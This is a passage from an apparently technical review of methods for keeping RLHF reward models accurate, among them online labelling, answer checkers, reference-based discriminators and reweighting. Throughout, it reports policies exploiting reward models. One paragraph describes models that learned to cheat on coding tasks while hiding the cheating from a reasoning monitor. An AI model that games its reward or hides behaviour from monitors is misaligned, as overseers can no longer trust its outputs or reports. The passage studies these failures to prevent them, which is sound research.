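where p is the reward model's own Bradley-Terry probability and the KL term is a sum over tokens. The same batch supplies the pair that the labeller saw and the pair with the highest and lowest scores among the 16. The policy then takes a second step on 64 further prompts that receive no labels at all, where the updated reward model picks the pairs. So half of the prompts that train the policy depend entirely on the reward model's ability to generalise from its labels.

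Using a probability instead of the raw score removes two problems that joint training can cause. Random shifts in the offset c(x) cancel out before they reach the policy. And if the reward model multiplies all its margins by ten, the signal p − ½ still can't exceed ½. But a reward model that ranks outputs wrongly will still train the policy towards worse outputs.

Unlike the usual penalty, the KL term also measures the policy's divergence from a moving reference, π_avg, which is a running average of the policy's own weights, updated after every step. Because the average follows the policy, the penalty slows the policy's movement but doesn't limit its total distance from the original model. The algorithm therefore relies more on fresh labels to prevent over-optimisation.

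#### The collapse and the nudge

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave worse results than the new method, which adds a small positive constant, ε, to every signal. The paper calls this an affirmative nudge.

Suppose the reward model gives y a 70% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the update pushes y up and y′ down, each with a strength of 0.2. With ε = 0.05 (an invented value), the strengths become 0.25 for y and 0.15 for y′. It isn't obvious why this should matter, because adding a constant to every signal leaves the average policy gradient unchanged when the outputs come from the policy's full distribution.

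The outputs here don't, and this may be the explanation. To generate them, the policy samples only from its five most probable tokens at each position. If Z is the total probability of those five, the average effect of the nudge at that position is

ε · Σ (π/Z) · ∇log π = ε · (1/Z) · Σ ∇π = ε · ∇log Z,

where the sums run over the five tokens. (This is exact for randomly chosen outputs and approximate for those picked by score.) The nudge therefore keeps moving probability toward tokens that the policy already considers likely. That would prevent the collapse if its cause was probability leaking into unlikely tokens, though the comparison of runs with and without the nudge doesn't establish the cause.

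#### Choosing which pairs to label

The exploration version adds 100 small networks to the reward model, which together make it less than 5% larger. For each prompt, the algorithm sends the labeller the two outputs whose predicted winner varies most across these networks. In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would teach the reward model almost nothing. The pair with the most disagreement is "positive" and "Neutral."

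With exploration, online training on fewer than 20,000 choices matched offline training on 200,000. This more than tenfold reduction came from frequent updates, the nudge and the choice of pairs together. The reward model also mattered, since updating the policy directly from the choices beat offline training but did much worse than the online version with a reward model.

The paper's headline figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. It comes from fitting the win rate after n choices with the curve

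w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

and extending the curves until a million online labels match a billion offline ones. No run went anywhere near a billion, which is 5,000 times the size of the training set. The curve also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison with the original policy.

#### Why continuing the policy worked here

The online policy did best even though it never restarts, while the policies that Wolf and colleagues continued from round to round did worst. The two studies differ in model size, algorithm and much else, but the supply of labels is a likely reason for the different results. Wolf and colleagues collected 1,000 comparisons and then took 6,000 policy steps, or one comparison for every six steps. The online algorithm takes two policy steps for every 64 comparisons, or 32 comparisons per step. That is nearly 200 times as many, though this is only a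 rough guide because the steps aren't the same size. A policy that moves a long way between labels has more time to exploit an error before the labeller sees it, and it may end up where better labels can't bring it back.

### The cost of asking people

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls iterated training effective but naturally expensive and slow. Frequent updates reduce the number of labels but make training wait for them more often. If labellers returned each batch of 64 in ten minutes, a run of 3,125 batches would spend about 22 days waiting, and a run of 20,000 choices (about 313 batches) would spend about two. Developers could continue training while the labels come in, but the labels would then describe a slightly older policy.

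Simulated labellers also hide problems with the labels themselves, because in both studies the model that supplied the labels also judged the final policies. A policy that learned to exploit an error in the 7-billion-parameter gold model or the Gemini-based labeller would score higher. The experiments test whether a small reward model can keep up with a larger one, but they don't show how real labellers would cope with outputs that get better at looking good.

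### Errors that the labels don't correct

A comparison records which output a person preferred but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a policy that exploits this. When a prompt contained "can you", the policy tended to write either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

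In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, only the winning answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the losing answer did. A small survey of people showed a similar pattern, with 36.05% and 1.31%. The labels were correct, because the winning answers were better, but the reward model also learned to favour the word itself. When Hahm and colleagues gave it pairs of answers with similar content, only one of which mentioned "AI", it scored that one higher 76.9% of the time. PPO then raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from about 19% to 100%.

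Iterated training took several rounds to help. In each round after the first, the team collected comparisons from the best policy so far on 2,560 new prompts, added them to the old data, and trained the original policy against a new reward model. The second and third rounds were no better than the first. The word spread more slowly in the fourth round and much less in the fifth, but answer quality also improved more slowly.

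It took so long because the optimised policy mentioned "AI" in nearly every answer. In most new pairs both answers contained the word, as with the policy that writes C 99% of the time, so these pairs couldn't show the reward model that the word was irrelevant. They only diluted the older pairs, in which the word was correlated with quality.

The labeller, GPT-4.1, could have corrected the error. On a separate set of pairs with similar content, it preferred the answer *without* the word 79.4% of the time, but the policy never generated such pairs. Hahm and colleagues deliberately introduced the link between the word and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces anything similar. If it does, collecting more labels on the policy's own outputs is an inefficient remedy. A few comparisons between edited versions of the same answer would probably help more.

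Even correct labels on the right outputs can fail to keep the reward model accurate if it is too simple to fit them. In a small simulation from *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, a policy searched a ten-dimensional space for the point with the highest true reward. The reward model was a small neural network, retrained on the exact true reward of the 50 most recent samples. The policy first approached the best point and then drifted away from it. A reward model with more capacity improved the result substantially. Forgetting may also have contributed, because the network stopped training on older samples.

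The paper argues that ordinary training is short-sighted because the policy treats the current reward model as permanent. If the policy took the next update into account, it would gain less from an overrated output, since labelling that output will soon lower its score. The proposed correction rewards the policy for this kind of foresight. In its simplest practical form, it adds a multiple of

r_new(x, y) − r_old(x, y)

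to the score, where the two terms come from the reward model after and before its latest update. If fresh labels have just lowered the score of some kind of output, the policy moves away from it faster than the new score alone would make it.

In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, a pairwise version of this correction won 242 comparisons against ordinary iterated training, lost 201 and tied 374. Another version won 440 and lost 256, but it used the simulated labeller when choosing which outputs to train on, so it had information the ordinary method lacked. Only the last layer of the reward model was trainable, and a more flexible reward model might have needed the correction less.

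Rewarding foresight also carries a risk. In the exact theory, the policy gains from any output that will raise all its future scores, and an output could do that by making the reward model more accurate or by inflating its scores.

### Does the cycle of exploit and correction ever end?

Iterated RLHF resembles adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that fool a classifier, add them to the training data with the right labels, and repeat. In RLHF, optimising the policy is what finds the inputs that fool the reward model. Adversarial training makes classifiers harder to fool, but new attacks still succeed, so it is unclear whether repeating the RLHF loop would ever eliminate all exploits.

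Many plans for aligning an AI system use a second system to train or check it. The research organisation FAR AI argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that such plans fail if the first system exploits the second. RLHF training partly rewards the policy for exploiting the reward model. FAR AI acknowledges that human feedback during training helps, but the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them, or it may learn to trick the people.

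One reply is that the reward model only has to be accurate about the outputs that the current policy might produce before the next batch of labels. Developers deploy the policy, not the reward model, so exploits that the policy never finds do no harm. On this view, a fragile reward model only increases the number of labels that training needs, and larger models have so far tended to need fewer.

The number of labels could still be decisive. Suppose a reward model has 20 separate flaws, and the policy can combine them in any way. Twenty corrections are enough if correcting one example of a flaw removes it everywhere, but if every combination needs its own correction, it takes about a million. The difference would matter most for tasks the policy can't already do, because learning them takes many more training steps, which give the policy many more chances to find an exploit between labels.

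Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if training a policy against it, collecting comparisons from that policy and refitting would give the same reward model back. A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges quickly to a unique stable model under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs, and RLHF generally doesn't meet it. In the example with A, B and C at β = 0.005, lowering C's score from 0.64 to 0.61 cuts its share of the outputs from 69% to less than 1%. At β = 0.05, the same change only cuts it from 5% to 3%, so a stronger KL penalty should make repeated retraining steadier.

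Without the guarantee, the loop may still stabilise, and over four rounds with a simulated labeller it mostly did. But a stable reward model can still be wrong. If a policy mentions "AI" in every answer, fresh comparisons of its outputs provide no evidence for changing how the reward model scores the word. Fresh labels also can't correct errors that labellers don't notice, such as false claims they can't check, and more rounds would reinforce those errors in the reward model.

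People also disagree about whether temporary exploits leave lasting damage. Some think a policy that exploits the reward model for a while and is then corrected is no worse for it. Others think training may have strengthened some unwanted tendency, and that later corrections may teach the policy to hide it instead of removing it. Wolf and colleagues found a simpler kind of lasting damage, in which over-optimised policies failed to recover under better reward models, but they didn't test for hidden tendencies.

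One proposal would make the dispute less important. After each round of training, people check the new policy's outputs. If the policy has exploited the reward model, the developers refit the reward model to the new labels and return the policy to its last good checkpoint, so that it doesn't keep what it learned from a faulty reward. They then train it again, and move on only when people approve of the result. A cruder version restarts from the supervised model in every round. Both methods use more compute, and the checkpoint method might also use many more labels, because people may have to reject several policies before they approve one.

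## Can verified answers or reference examples take the place of human labels?

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and labellers miss some errors. Two cheaper sources of information could keep a reward model from drifting as it is updated. When a task has a known solution, a program can check the policy's answer. For other tasks, developers can collect examples of good outputs in advance and train the reward model to score them above the policy's current outputs. Both methods provide new labels for the policy's latest outputs without waiting for people to judge them.

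### Labels from an answer checker

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated a reward model for maths using Math-Verify, a checker that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the known one. On a test set of 549 correct and 549 incorrect solutions, the checker's acceptances were reliable, since 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, a precision of 96%. But 204 of the 738 solutions it rejected (28%) were also correct, often rejected because it couldn't parse their format, so its recall was only 63%.

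Cooper's training step uses the acceptances as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem. The reward model, which also sees the known answer, scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. The checker looks for solutions it accepts, and the algorithm picks one at random as the positive example.
3. An assistant language model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. If the checker still accepts the result, the assistant tries again.
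4. The reward model takes a step on the usual preference loss, with the original solution as the winner and the rewritten one as the loser.

Many of the solutions the checker rejects are correct but in an unusual format, so using them as negatives would mislabel them. Rewriting avoids this problem and also produces pairs that share most of their wording but differ in correctness, so the reward model can't separate them by length or tone. The policy that kept mentioning "AI" failed to generate such pairs.

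The team trained two small models on 10,000 problems and tested them on five maths benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Checker alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Reward model updated by Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The paper reports an average of 38.9 for the fixed reward model on Qwen, but the five individual scores (30.78, 72.04, 29.70, 1.43 and 11.89) average 29.2. It also describes the fall from 54.9 to 38.9 as a 16% relative decrease, but the fall is 16 percentage points. If the five individual scores are right, the policy lost about 26 points, or nearly half its accuracy.

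With the fixed reward model, the average score jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 and the policy's accuracy on one benchmark began to collapse. The average score stayed near 0.5 with Cooper, and accuracy kept improving.

Hong and colleagues also tracked the updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set, where it stayed near 89.7%. This is good evidence that the updates didn't damage its general ability to recognise correct solutions, but not that the model resists exploitation, because the policy exploited the fixed reward model, which scored 89.4% on the same test. The test solutions came from other language models, so they may not have resembled the exploits.

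Cooper's advantage over the checker alone was only about half a point on each model. The checker doesn't drift and needs no reward model, so where a checker exists, the gain from joint training has to justify a lot of extra machinery. It might do so on tasks where the checker rejects many good answers, since the reward model can give those answers credit. But the reward model also stops updating when the policy most needs it to, because if the checker accepts none of the 16 solutions to a problem, there is no positive example to learn from, even if the reward model scored the wrong solutions highly.

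### Turning one verdict into a reward for every step

A checker gives one verdict on a whole solution, which may contain dozens of steps. PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards), which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, derives a reward for each token from those verdicts. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME trains the policy alongside a process reward model that learns online from outcome labels alone.

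The process reward model is itself a language model, π_φ. Its reward for token t is

r_t = β log( π_φ(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ),

where s_t is the text so far. As *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* sets out, training adds up these rewards over the solution and treats σ(Σ r_t) as the predicted chance that the answer is correct. The loss is −log σ(Σ r_t) for a correct solution and −log( 1 − σ(Σ r_t) ) for an incorrect one.

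An offline version would fit this model once, to the starting policy's attempts, and then freeze it. The policy could later exploit the model by producing attempts unlike those it was fitted to, as happened with Choudhury's frozen process reward model for household tasks. The online version refits the model to the policy's latest attempts. This takes extra computation but no extra labelling, because the checker marks those attempts anyway. PRIME also adds the checker's verdicts directly to the policy's reward, so a correct answer still earns some reward even if the process rewards are poor.

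Online labels correct the total reward more reliably than its distribution over steps. Suppose a correct solution has three steps. Rewards of 1, 1 and 1 add up to 3, and so do rewards of 4, −3 and 2, so the loss is 0.05 in both cases. But after the first step, the remaining rewards add up to 2 in the first set and −1 in the second, and the negative total would discourage the middle step even though the solution is correct. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* describes this as a mismatch between training the reward model on whole solutions and using it to score unfinished ones.

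Several attempts at one problem can narrow down the step rewards, because attempts that share a step may end differently. This may explain a result in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), where adding solutions per problem helped such models more than adding problems did. Training on step-by-step labels brought no further improvement. However, that experiment used the models to choose among sampled solutions, which puts less pressure on individual step rewards than training a policy does.

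*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME applies only to tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes. PRIME therefore has no label for whether a letter of condolence sounds sincere.

### Reference answers as permanent winners

For tasks like that letter, developers can use reference examples. The method comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a 2014 technique for generating images. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real, and the generator G turns random noise z into images that D should mistake for real ones:

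min over G, max over D: E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log( 1 − D(G(z)) ) ].

Researchers later used a discriminator's output as a reward for imitating expert behaviour. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) applied this idea to preference training, using GPT-4's answers as references.

A more recent method is GAD (generative adversarial distillation), from Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. It trains a small model to imitate a larger one whose text is available but whose probabilities are not. Writing y_ref for the larger model's answer and y for the policy's, the objective is

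max over the policy, min over D: E[ −log σ( D(x, y_ref) − D(x, y) ) ].

The discriminator's loss is the ordinary preference loss, except that the reference answer is always the preferred one. GRPO trains the policy to maximise the reward D(x, y).

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derive what an ideal discriminator would learn from this loss:

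D(x, y) = log( p_ref(y|x) / π(y|x) ) + c(x),

where p_ref is the distribution of reference answers. The reward for an answer is high if the reference model writes it more often than the policy does. How good the answer is doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose the reference model gives long answers 60% of the time and the policy gives them 40% of the time. The table compares a discriminator frozen at that point with one that is updated as the policy changes.

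| Policy's share of long answers | Reward for long over short, frozen | Reward for long over short, updated |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.81 | −0.98 |

The updated discriminator stops rewarding length once the policy's answers are as long as the references, and penalises it if they become longer. The frozen discriminator was perfectly accurate when training began, but it keeps rewarding length until nearly every answer is long.

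Ye and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they trained a discriminator on a fixed policy's outputs, froze it and used it as the reward. After around 300 steps, the policy was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from the style of the references. When they kept updating the discriminator throughout training, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

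This is strong evidence for updating a discriminator but weaker evidence for updating a preference reward model. A frozen discriminator becomes wrong whenever the policy changes, because its correct output depends on the policy. A reward model that predicted human preferences perfectly would stay correct. Real reward models need updates only because they make errors on unfamiliar outputs. If the policy matches the references exactly at the end of training, the ideal discriminator gives every answer to a prompt the same score, so it would be useless for training a new policy.

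GAD used GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts as its references. With GPT-4o as the judge, the largest policy (14 billion parameters) scored 52.1, compared with 50.6 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat itself. Human judges also preferred GAD's outputs in most comparisons. However, the team chose checkpoints partly by whether their answers had an acceptable length, so length may not have been fully under control.

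### Reference images and videos

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reference-based updates on PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. Their method, Adv-GRPO, trains the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 against PickScore. It updates PickScore only when generated images score higher on average than reference images, which the team takes as a warning that the generator is exploiting the reward model. The reference images came from a different generator, Qwen-Image.

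The policy trained against the fixed version scored 22.82 on the original PickScore, and the policy trained against the updated version scored almost the same, 22.78. Yet human experts preferred the second policy's image quality in 70.0% of comparisons, so the original PickScore didn't capture a difference that was clear to people. The updates didn't remove all of PickScore's bias. Judges preferred the second policy's images to the untrained generator's for their aesthetics, but technical quality had declined.

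A second version of Adv-GRPO used no preference model. It put a small scoring layer on top of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and trained that layer to distinguish reference images from generated ones. Judges preferred the resulting images to those the generator made before this training on aesthetics (72.4% of comparisons), quality and fit to the prompt. They also clearly preferred them to images from a generator fine-tuned directly on the references. In this case, reference examples improved outputs by human standards without any preference labels in the reward, though the generator, Qwen-Image, may have learned from such labels in its earlier training.

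Updating the reward model on reference examples can also fail. In Su, Han and colleagues' *CORE* (2026), the policy generates short videos, and the reward model takes the generator's internal representation of them as input. With a fixed reward model, the share of videos with substantial motion fell from 68% to 28% over 1,000 steps while the reward rose. With a reward model updated on real and generated videos, the share rose as high as 90%, then fell to between 17% and 19% as the policy began producing nearly static videos, which score well on measures of frame-to-frame consistency.

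Su and colleagues trace part of the problem to the target they set for the policy. They penalised it whenever a video scored below 0.9, but their reward model gave real videos only about 0.55. The policy therefore had to keep changing even when its videos scored as high as real ones.

Their method, CoRe, makes two main changes to the policy's training. The penalty now disappears once a generated video scores as high as a real video for the same prompt, and another term keeps the internal features of the two videos similar. CoRe also gives the reward model real videos of low quality. Its loss is

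softplus( ℓ(generated) − ℓ(good real) ) + 0.5 · softplus( ℓ(poor real) − ℓ(good real) ),

where ℓ is the reward model's raw score and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z). The first term alone could teach the reward model to detect signs that a video is artificial, which may have nothing to do with quality. Both videos in the second term are real, so the reward model has to learn what makes one better. That information comes from an existing set of preference pairs, so CoRe needs no new labels but still depends on old ones.

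In the main results, CoRe keeps motion at 87% and raises the average of six quality measures from 81.4 to 84.1. But the appendix lists lower averages for the final runs, 81.0 and 81.4, which would mean no overall improvement on the starting model. The appendix also says that each variant trained the generator for only 100 steps from a shared checkpoint, whereas the slower of the two collapsing runs had made 550 generator updates when its motion score reached 19%. CoRe delayed the collapse, but these runs were too short to show that CoRe prevented it.

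### When the discriminator learns too fast

A discriminator can also become too good. Early in training, the policy may have an obvious habit that the references lack, such as opening every answer with the same phrase. A discriminator that spots this phrase can identify the policy's outputs almost perfectly and give them all very low scores. The small differences between those scores are then a poor guide to what the policy should change. GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies the differences even if they are mostly noise.

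Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, dealt with this problem in a system that plays chords along with a live melody. They started with a reward for harmony between chords and melody, which the policy exploited by repeating a few safe chords. They therefore trained a discriminator to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in songs, and added

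R = −log( 1 − D(y) )

to the reward, where D(y) is the estimated probability that the sequence came from a real song. If D rates one sequence at 0.01 and another at 0.02, their rewards differ by only 0.01. Ratings of 0.5 and 0.6 give a difference of 0.22, which is much more useful for training.

To keep the ratings in the useful range, Wu and colleagues slow the discriminator's training. For the first 200 steps, they update it once for every five policy updates. After that, they update it only when the recent average of R is above 1, which corresponds to a rating of about 0.63 and means the policy has nearly caught up.

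In simulations, removing only the discriminator made the chords less varied. Twelve experienced musicians played with the full system and with an earlier one trained mainly for harmony. They rated the full system higher for speed of adaptation and for their own sense of control. These ratings are weaker evidence of the discriminator's effect, because the two systems had different training data and the full system also received a bonus for randomness.

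The image and video projects use the opposite ratio, with about ten reward-model updates for each policy update. The difference probably comes from the size of the part being trained. CoRe and the DINO version of Adv-GRPO update only a small network on top of existing features, which limits how much faster it can improve than the policy, while the music discriminator is a complete transformer. A suitable ratio therefore depends on both networks, and a rule based on their current scores, like the one for music, should transfer better than a fixed number.

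Ye and colleagues reduce the initial gap with a warm-up, in which they fine-tune the policy on the reference answers and train the discriminator on the same data. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, skipping the policy's warm-up lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.7, a drop they attribute to the early outputs being too easy for the discriminator to identify. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered it to 49.0, slightly below the score from ordinary fine-tuning.

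### Remembering past failures

GAD trains its discriminator only on the policy's current outputs, so the discriminator can forget what it learned from earlier ones and drift, as any updated reward model can. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a policy invents facts, then switches to unhelpful refusals. If the policy later returns to inventing facts, the discriminator may no longer give them a low score.

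Their remedy, persistent negatives, fills half of each discriminator batch with old comparisons from a pool of 4,096. Each comparison includes the prompt, the reference answer and the old policy answer. The batch size stays the same, so the method adds no discriminator training. The policy still trains only on fresh outputs.

The pool also makes the reward less sensitive to sudden changes in the policy. Suppose the references use approach A 80% of the time and approach B 20%, and the policy currently does the reverse. An ideal discriminator trained on current outputs scores A above B by log 16, or 2.77. If the pool contains equal amounts of A and B, an equal mix of pool and current outputs is 35% A and 65% B. Training on that mix reduces the gap to 2.01, so the policy still moves toward A, but less abruptly.

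The pool that provides this stability also biases the reward. Once the policy matches the references at 80% A, the gap should be zero, but with the same pool the mixture is 65% A, which leaves a gap of 0.77 and pushes the policy past the references. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate only if it reduces the variance of the discriminator's estimates by more than the square of the bias it adds.

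The bias is probably small in their experiments because the pool holds only about the last 16 steps, too few for the policy to change much. A pool this short also can't preserve lessons from early in a 748-step run. A pool covering more steps would protect against older failures but add more bias.

Ma and colleagues compared persistent negatives with GAD on two policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using three AI judges and four sets of prompts. Persistent negatives scored higher in all 24 comparisons, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points. In one pair of runs, the discriminator ranked the policy's answers above the references more than half the time at only one check with persistent negatives, compared with six with GAD. The gains over GAD are modest but about as large as GAD's own gains over ordinary fine-tuning in the same tests, which ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points.

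### How much human preference do the references contain?

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* provides the most direct measurement, because it tests the reward model on human choices. The initial reward model, trained on about 20,000 human comparisons, correctly predicted 63.0% of held-out choices. The method then alternated between updating the policy and retraining the reward model on both the original human comparisons and pairs of GPT-4 and policy answers to the same prompts. After three rounds, accuracy had risen to 67.6% with no new human labels.

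A reward model trained on all 86,000 human comparisons in the dataset reached 72.3%. The 20,000 GPT-4 reference answers therefore gave about half the improvement that another 66,000 human comparisons would have.

The result depended on keeping the human comparisons. When the team removed them and trained on the reference pairs alone, accuracy fell to 56.6%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Telling GPT-4's answers from a weaker model's was a very different task from predicting which of two answers a person would choose.

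Retraining the reward model from scratch also mattered. When training instead continued from the previous version, the reward model's accuracy stayed around 64%, its predicted probabilities became less reliable, and it failed to improve the policy in the third round. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and simpler training methods than PPO, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems.

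In any system, reference labels should become less accurate as the policy improves. If people prefer the reference to the policy's answer 90% of the time, declaring the reference the winner is wrong for 10% of pairs. Once the two are equally good, it is wrong for half of them. Human labels would show that the policy had caught up, but reference labels continue to penalise any difference the discriminator can detect, including improvements.

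Rewarding resemblance to reference answers also preserves their faults. If the reference model flatters users in 30% of its answers, the ideal discriminator rewards the policy for doing the same. A preference model could push the rate toward zero if people dislike flattery when they compare answers. Harmless traits are copied too. When Mao and colleagues supplied anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw anime.

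References have one advantage over comparisons because they show what a good answer looks like. Anthropic's models learned from its early harmlessness labels what to avoid, but not how to reply well to a sensitive request. Well-written example replies would have addressed that gap directly, but people would have had to write or at least approve them. In Adv-GRPO, GAD and *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, the references came from other AI models, so any human preferences they contained were second-hand.

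Training on references may also fail to prevent a less visible kind of exploitation, in which a policy and its evaluator come to share the same blind spots. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns of this problem and treats adversarial training as a partial defence, because the reward model has to respond to the policy's current behaviour. But it concludes that this training still needs outside information about preferences. In the survey's closest example, a monitor that read models' written reasoning caught cheating on coding tasks, but when developers included the monitor in training, models learned to cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning.

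Verified answers and references are outside information, so they make this outcome less likely, but only for the qualities they measure. In Cooper, a solution that reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning can become a positive example, which trains the reward model to score such solutions higher. In GAD, a false claim in GPT-5-Chat's usual style may pass unnoticed, because style may be easier than truth for a discriminator with a few billion parameters to detect. The usual measurements wouldn't reveal either problem, because the checker would accept more answers and the discriminator would become less able to tell the policy's responses from the references, just as they would if training had succeeded.

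## Can the reward model be updated without any new labels?

New labels, answer checkers and reference examples add information from outside the training loop. Several methods instead update the reward model using only old labels and the policy's latest outputs. Those outputs can't show what people prefer, because nobody has judged them.

New outputs can still show which kinds of answer the reward model now has to score, so training can focus on the old labels most relevant to those answers. Using the outputs for anything more requires an assumption about which of them are good.

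### Giving old comparisons new weights

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a method called OCRM, which makes no guess about which new outputs are good. It refits the reward model to the original comparisons and multiplies the loss on each one by an importance weight,

w = [ π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x) ] / [ π_ref(y_w|x) · π_ref(y_l|x) ],

where y_w is the output people preferred, y_l is the other one, and π_ref is the policy that wrote both. If the current policy is ten times as likely to produce a pair, that pair counts ten times as much. With unlimited data, the weighted loss equals the loss on comparisons that people would have made between the current policy's outputs.

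In the example with outputs A, B and C, the reference policy writes A 49% of the time and C 2% of the time. After training at β = 0.01, the policy writes A 77% of the time and C 23%. The weight of a comparison between A and C is therefore (0.77/0.49) × (0.23/0.02), or about 18. Roughly 20 of every 1,000 old comparisons are between A and C. After weighting, they count as about 354, which is the number of A and C comparisons expected in 1,000 new pairs from the trained policy. Comparisons between A and B get a weight near zero because the policy has stopped writing B.

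The 20 comparisons still record only 20 human choices. If people prefer A 70% of the time, a sample of 20 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a sample of 354. Weighting could not have helped at all if C had never appeared in the old data.

The problem gets worse quickly as the policy moves away from the reference. The effective number of comparisons is roughly the actual number divided by the average squared weight, and that average is at least e^(2·KL), where KL is the policy's divergence from the reference. The exponent has a factor of 2 because each comparison contains two outputs. OCRM's experiments used 278,496 comparisons, which would be equivalent to at most about 13 equally weighted ones at a divergence of 5 nats. At 10 nats, a single comparison could dominate the fit. The policies in the experiments moved tens of nats. The paper's error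 bound also grows in proportion to the largest weight.

To control this, the experiments on language models raise the weights to the power 0.001. A weight of a million then becomes 1.014, and a weight of one millionth becomes 0.986, so all the old comparisons count almost equally when the reward model is refitted. The paper likens this to taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, but for its 106-token answers, the geometric mean would require a power of about 0.009.

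It is therefore unclear how much the weights contributed to OCRM's results, which look strong. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained to summarise Reddit posts beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. But OCRM also changes the KL penalty, measuring it from the policy at the start of each round rather than from the original model. In single runs, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the new penalty won 67.5%, and OCRM won 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Most of the two-round gain came from the penalty. The rest may have come from fitting a second reward model with somewhat different errors, which would have removed the reward for some of the policy's exploits. The paper doesn't include a run that refits the reward model with equal weights, which would have tested this. Powers between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates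 from 70.0% to 74.4%, with no clear trend.

The clearest support for importance weighting itself comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a known reward. The reward model was a network with four hidden units, and the importance weights were left at full strength. Ordinary training stalled, while OCRM came close to the best possible policy in three rounds. A network that small can't fit the true reward everywhere, so it matters where it fits best. If a reward model could fit human preferences everywhere, the importance weights would only add noise.

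### Why should wider differences be correct ones?

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, start from the observation that a reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt move closer together as the policy trains. They take this as a sign that the reward model can no longer tell the answers apart. For k answers to one prompt, they measure the spread of the scores as

J = (2/k²) · Σ σ( |r_i − r_j| ), summed over all pairs of answers.

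Each update then takes two steps. With θ for the reward model's weights and L for the usual preference loss on old human comparisons,

θ′ = θ + η ∇J(θ), then θ_new = θ − α ∇L(θ′).

The first step adjusts the reward model to widen the differences between its scores for the current policy's answers. The second step computes how this adjusted model should change to fit the old comparisons, and applies that change to the original weights. The adjusted model is then discarded.

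Widening the score differences does not make them correct. Because J uses the absolute difference, it rises as the gap between two scores widens, whichever answer scores higher. The first step therefore exaggerates the reward model's existing ranking, including its mistakes. The narrowing may not be a fault, because a consistently good policy will write answers of similar quality, and an accurate reward model should give them similar scores.

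Any information about which response is better has to come from the old comparisons. Dou and colleagues say the update learns most from comparisons that pull in the same direction as the widening, but the logistic loss implies the opposite. Suppose the reward model ranks an old pair correctly by a margin of 0.5, which gives the pair a pull of 1 − σ(0.5), or 0.38. If widening raises the margin to 1, the pull drops to 0.27. If widening lowers it to 0, the pull rises to 0.50. The update therefore gives the most weight to old comparisons whose margins the widening would reduce.

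The method is safer than it sounds. If the score were a weighted sum of fixed features, the procedure would only reweight the old comparisons. It could not change the reward for any feature on which the old pairs never differed, so it could neither amplify a new exploit nor correct one. In a deep network the features also change, so this holds only approximately.

MetaRM has the best human evaluation of the methods in this group. Raters compared answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy and its supervised starting point on 100 prompts per task, without knowing which model had written which answer. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won.

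| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 48 | 63 | 72 | 68 | – |
| Helpfulness | 44 | 65 | 69 | 65 | – |
| Summaries | 54 | 57 | 63 | 77 | 69 |

The policy improved for three or four rounds and then got worse on every task. GPT-4's judgements followed the same pattern. With 100 prompts, any one of these declines could be due to chance. But on the dialogue data the reward was still rising in the fourth round, as it would under over-optimisation.

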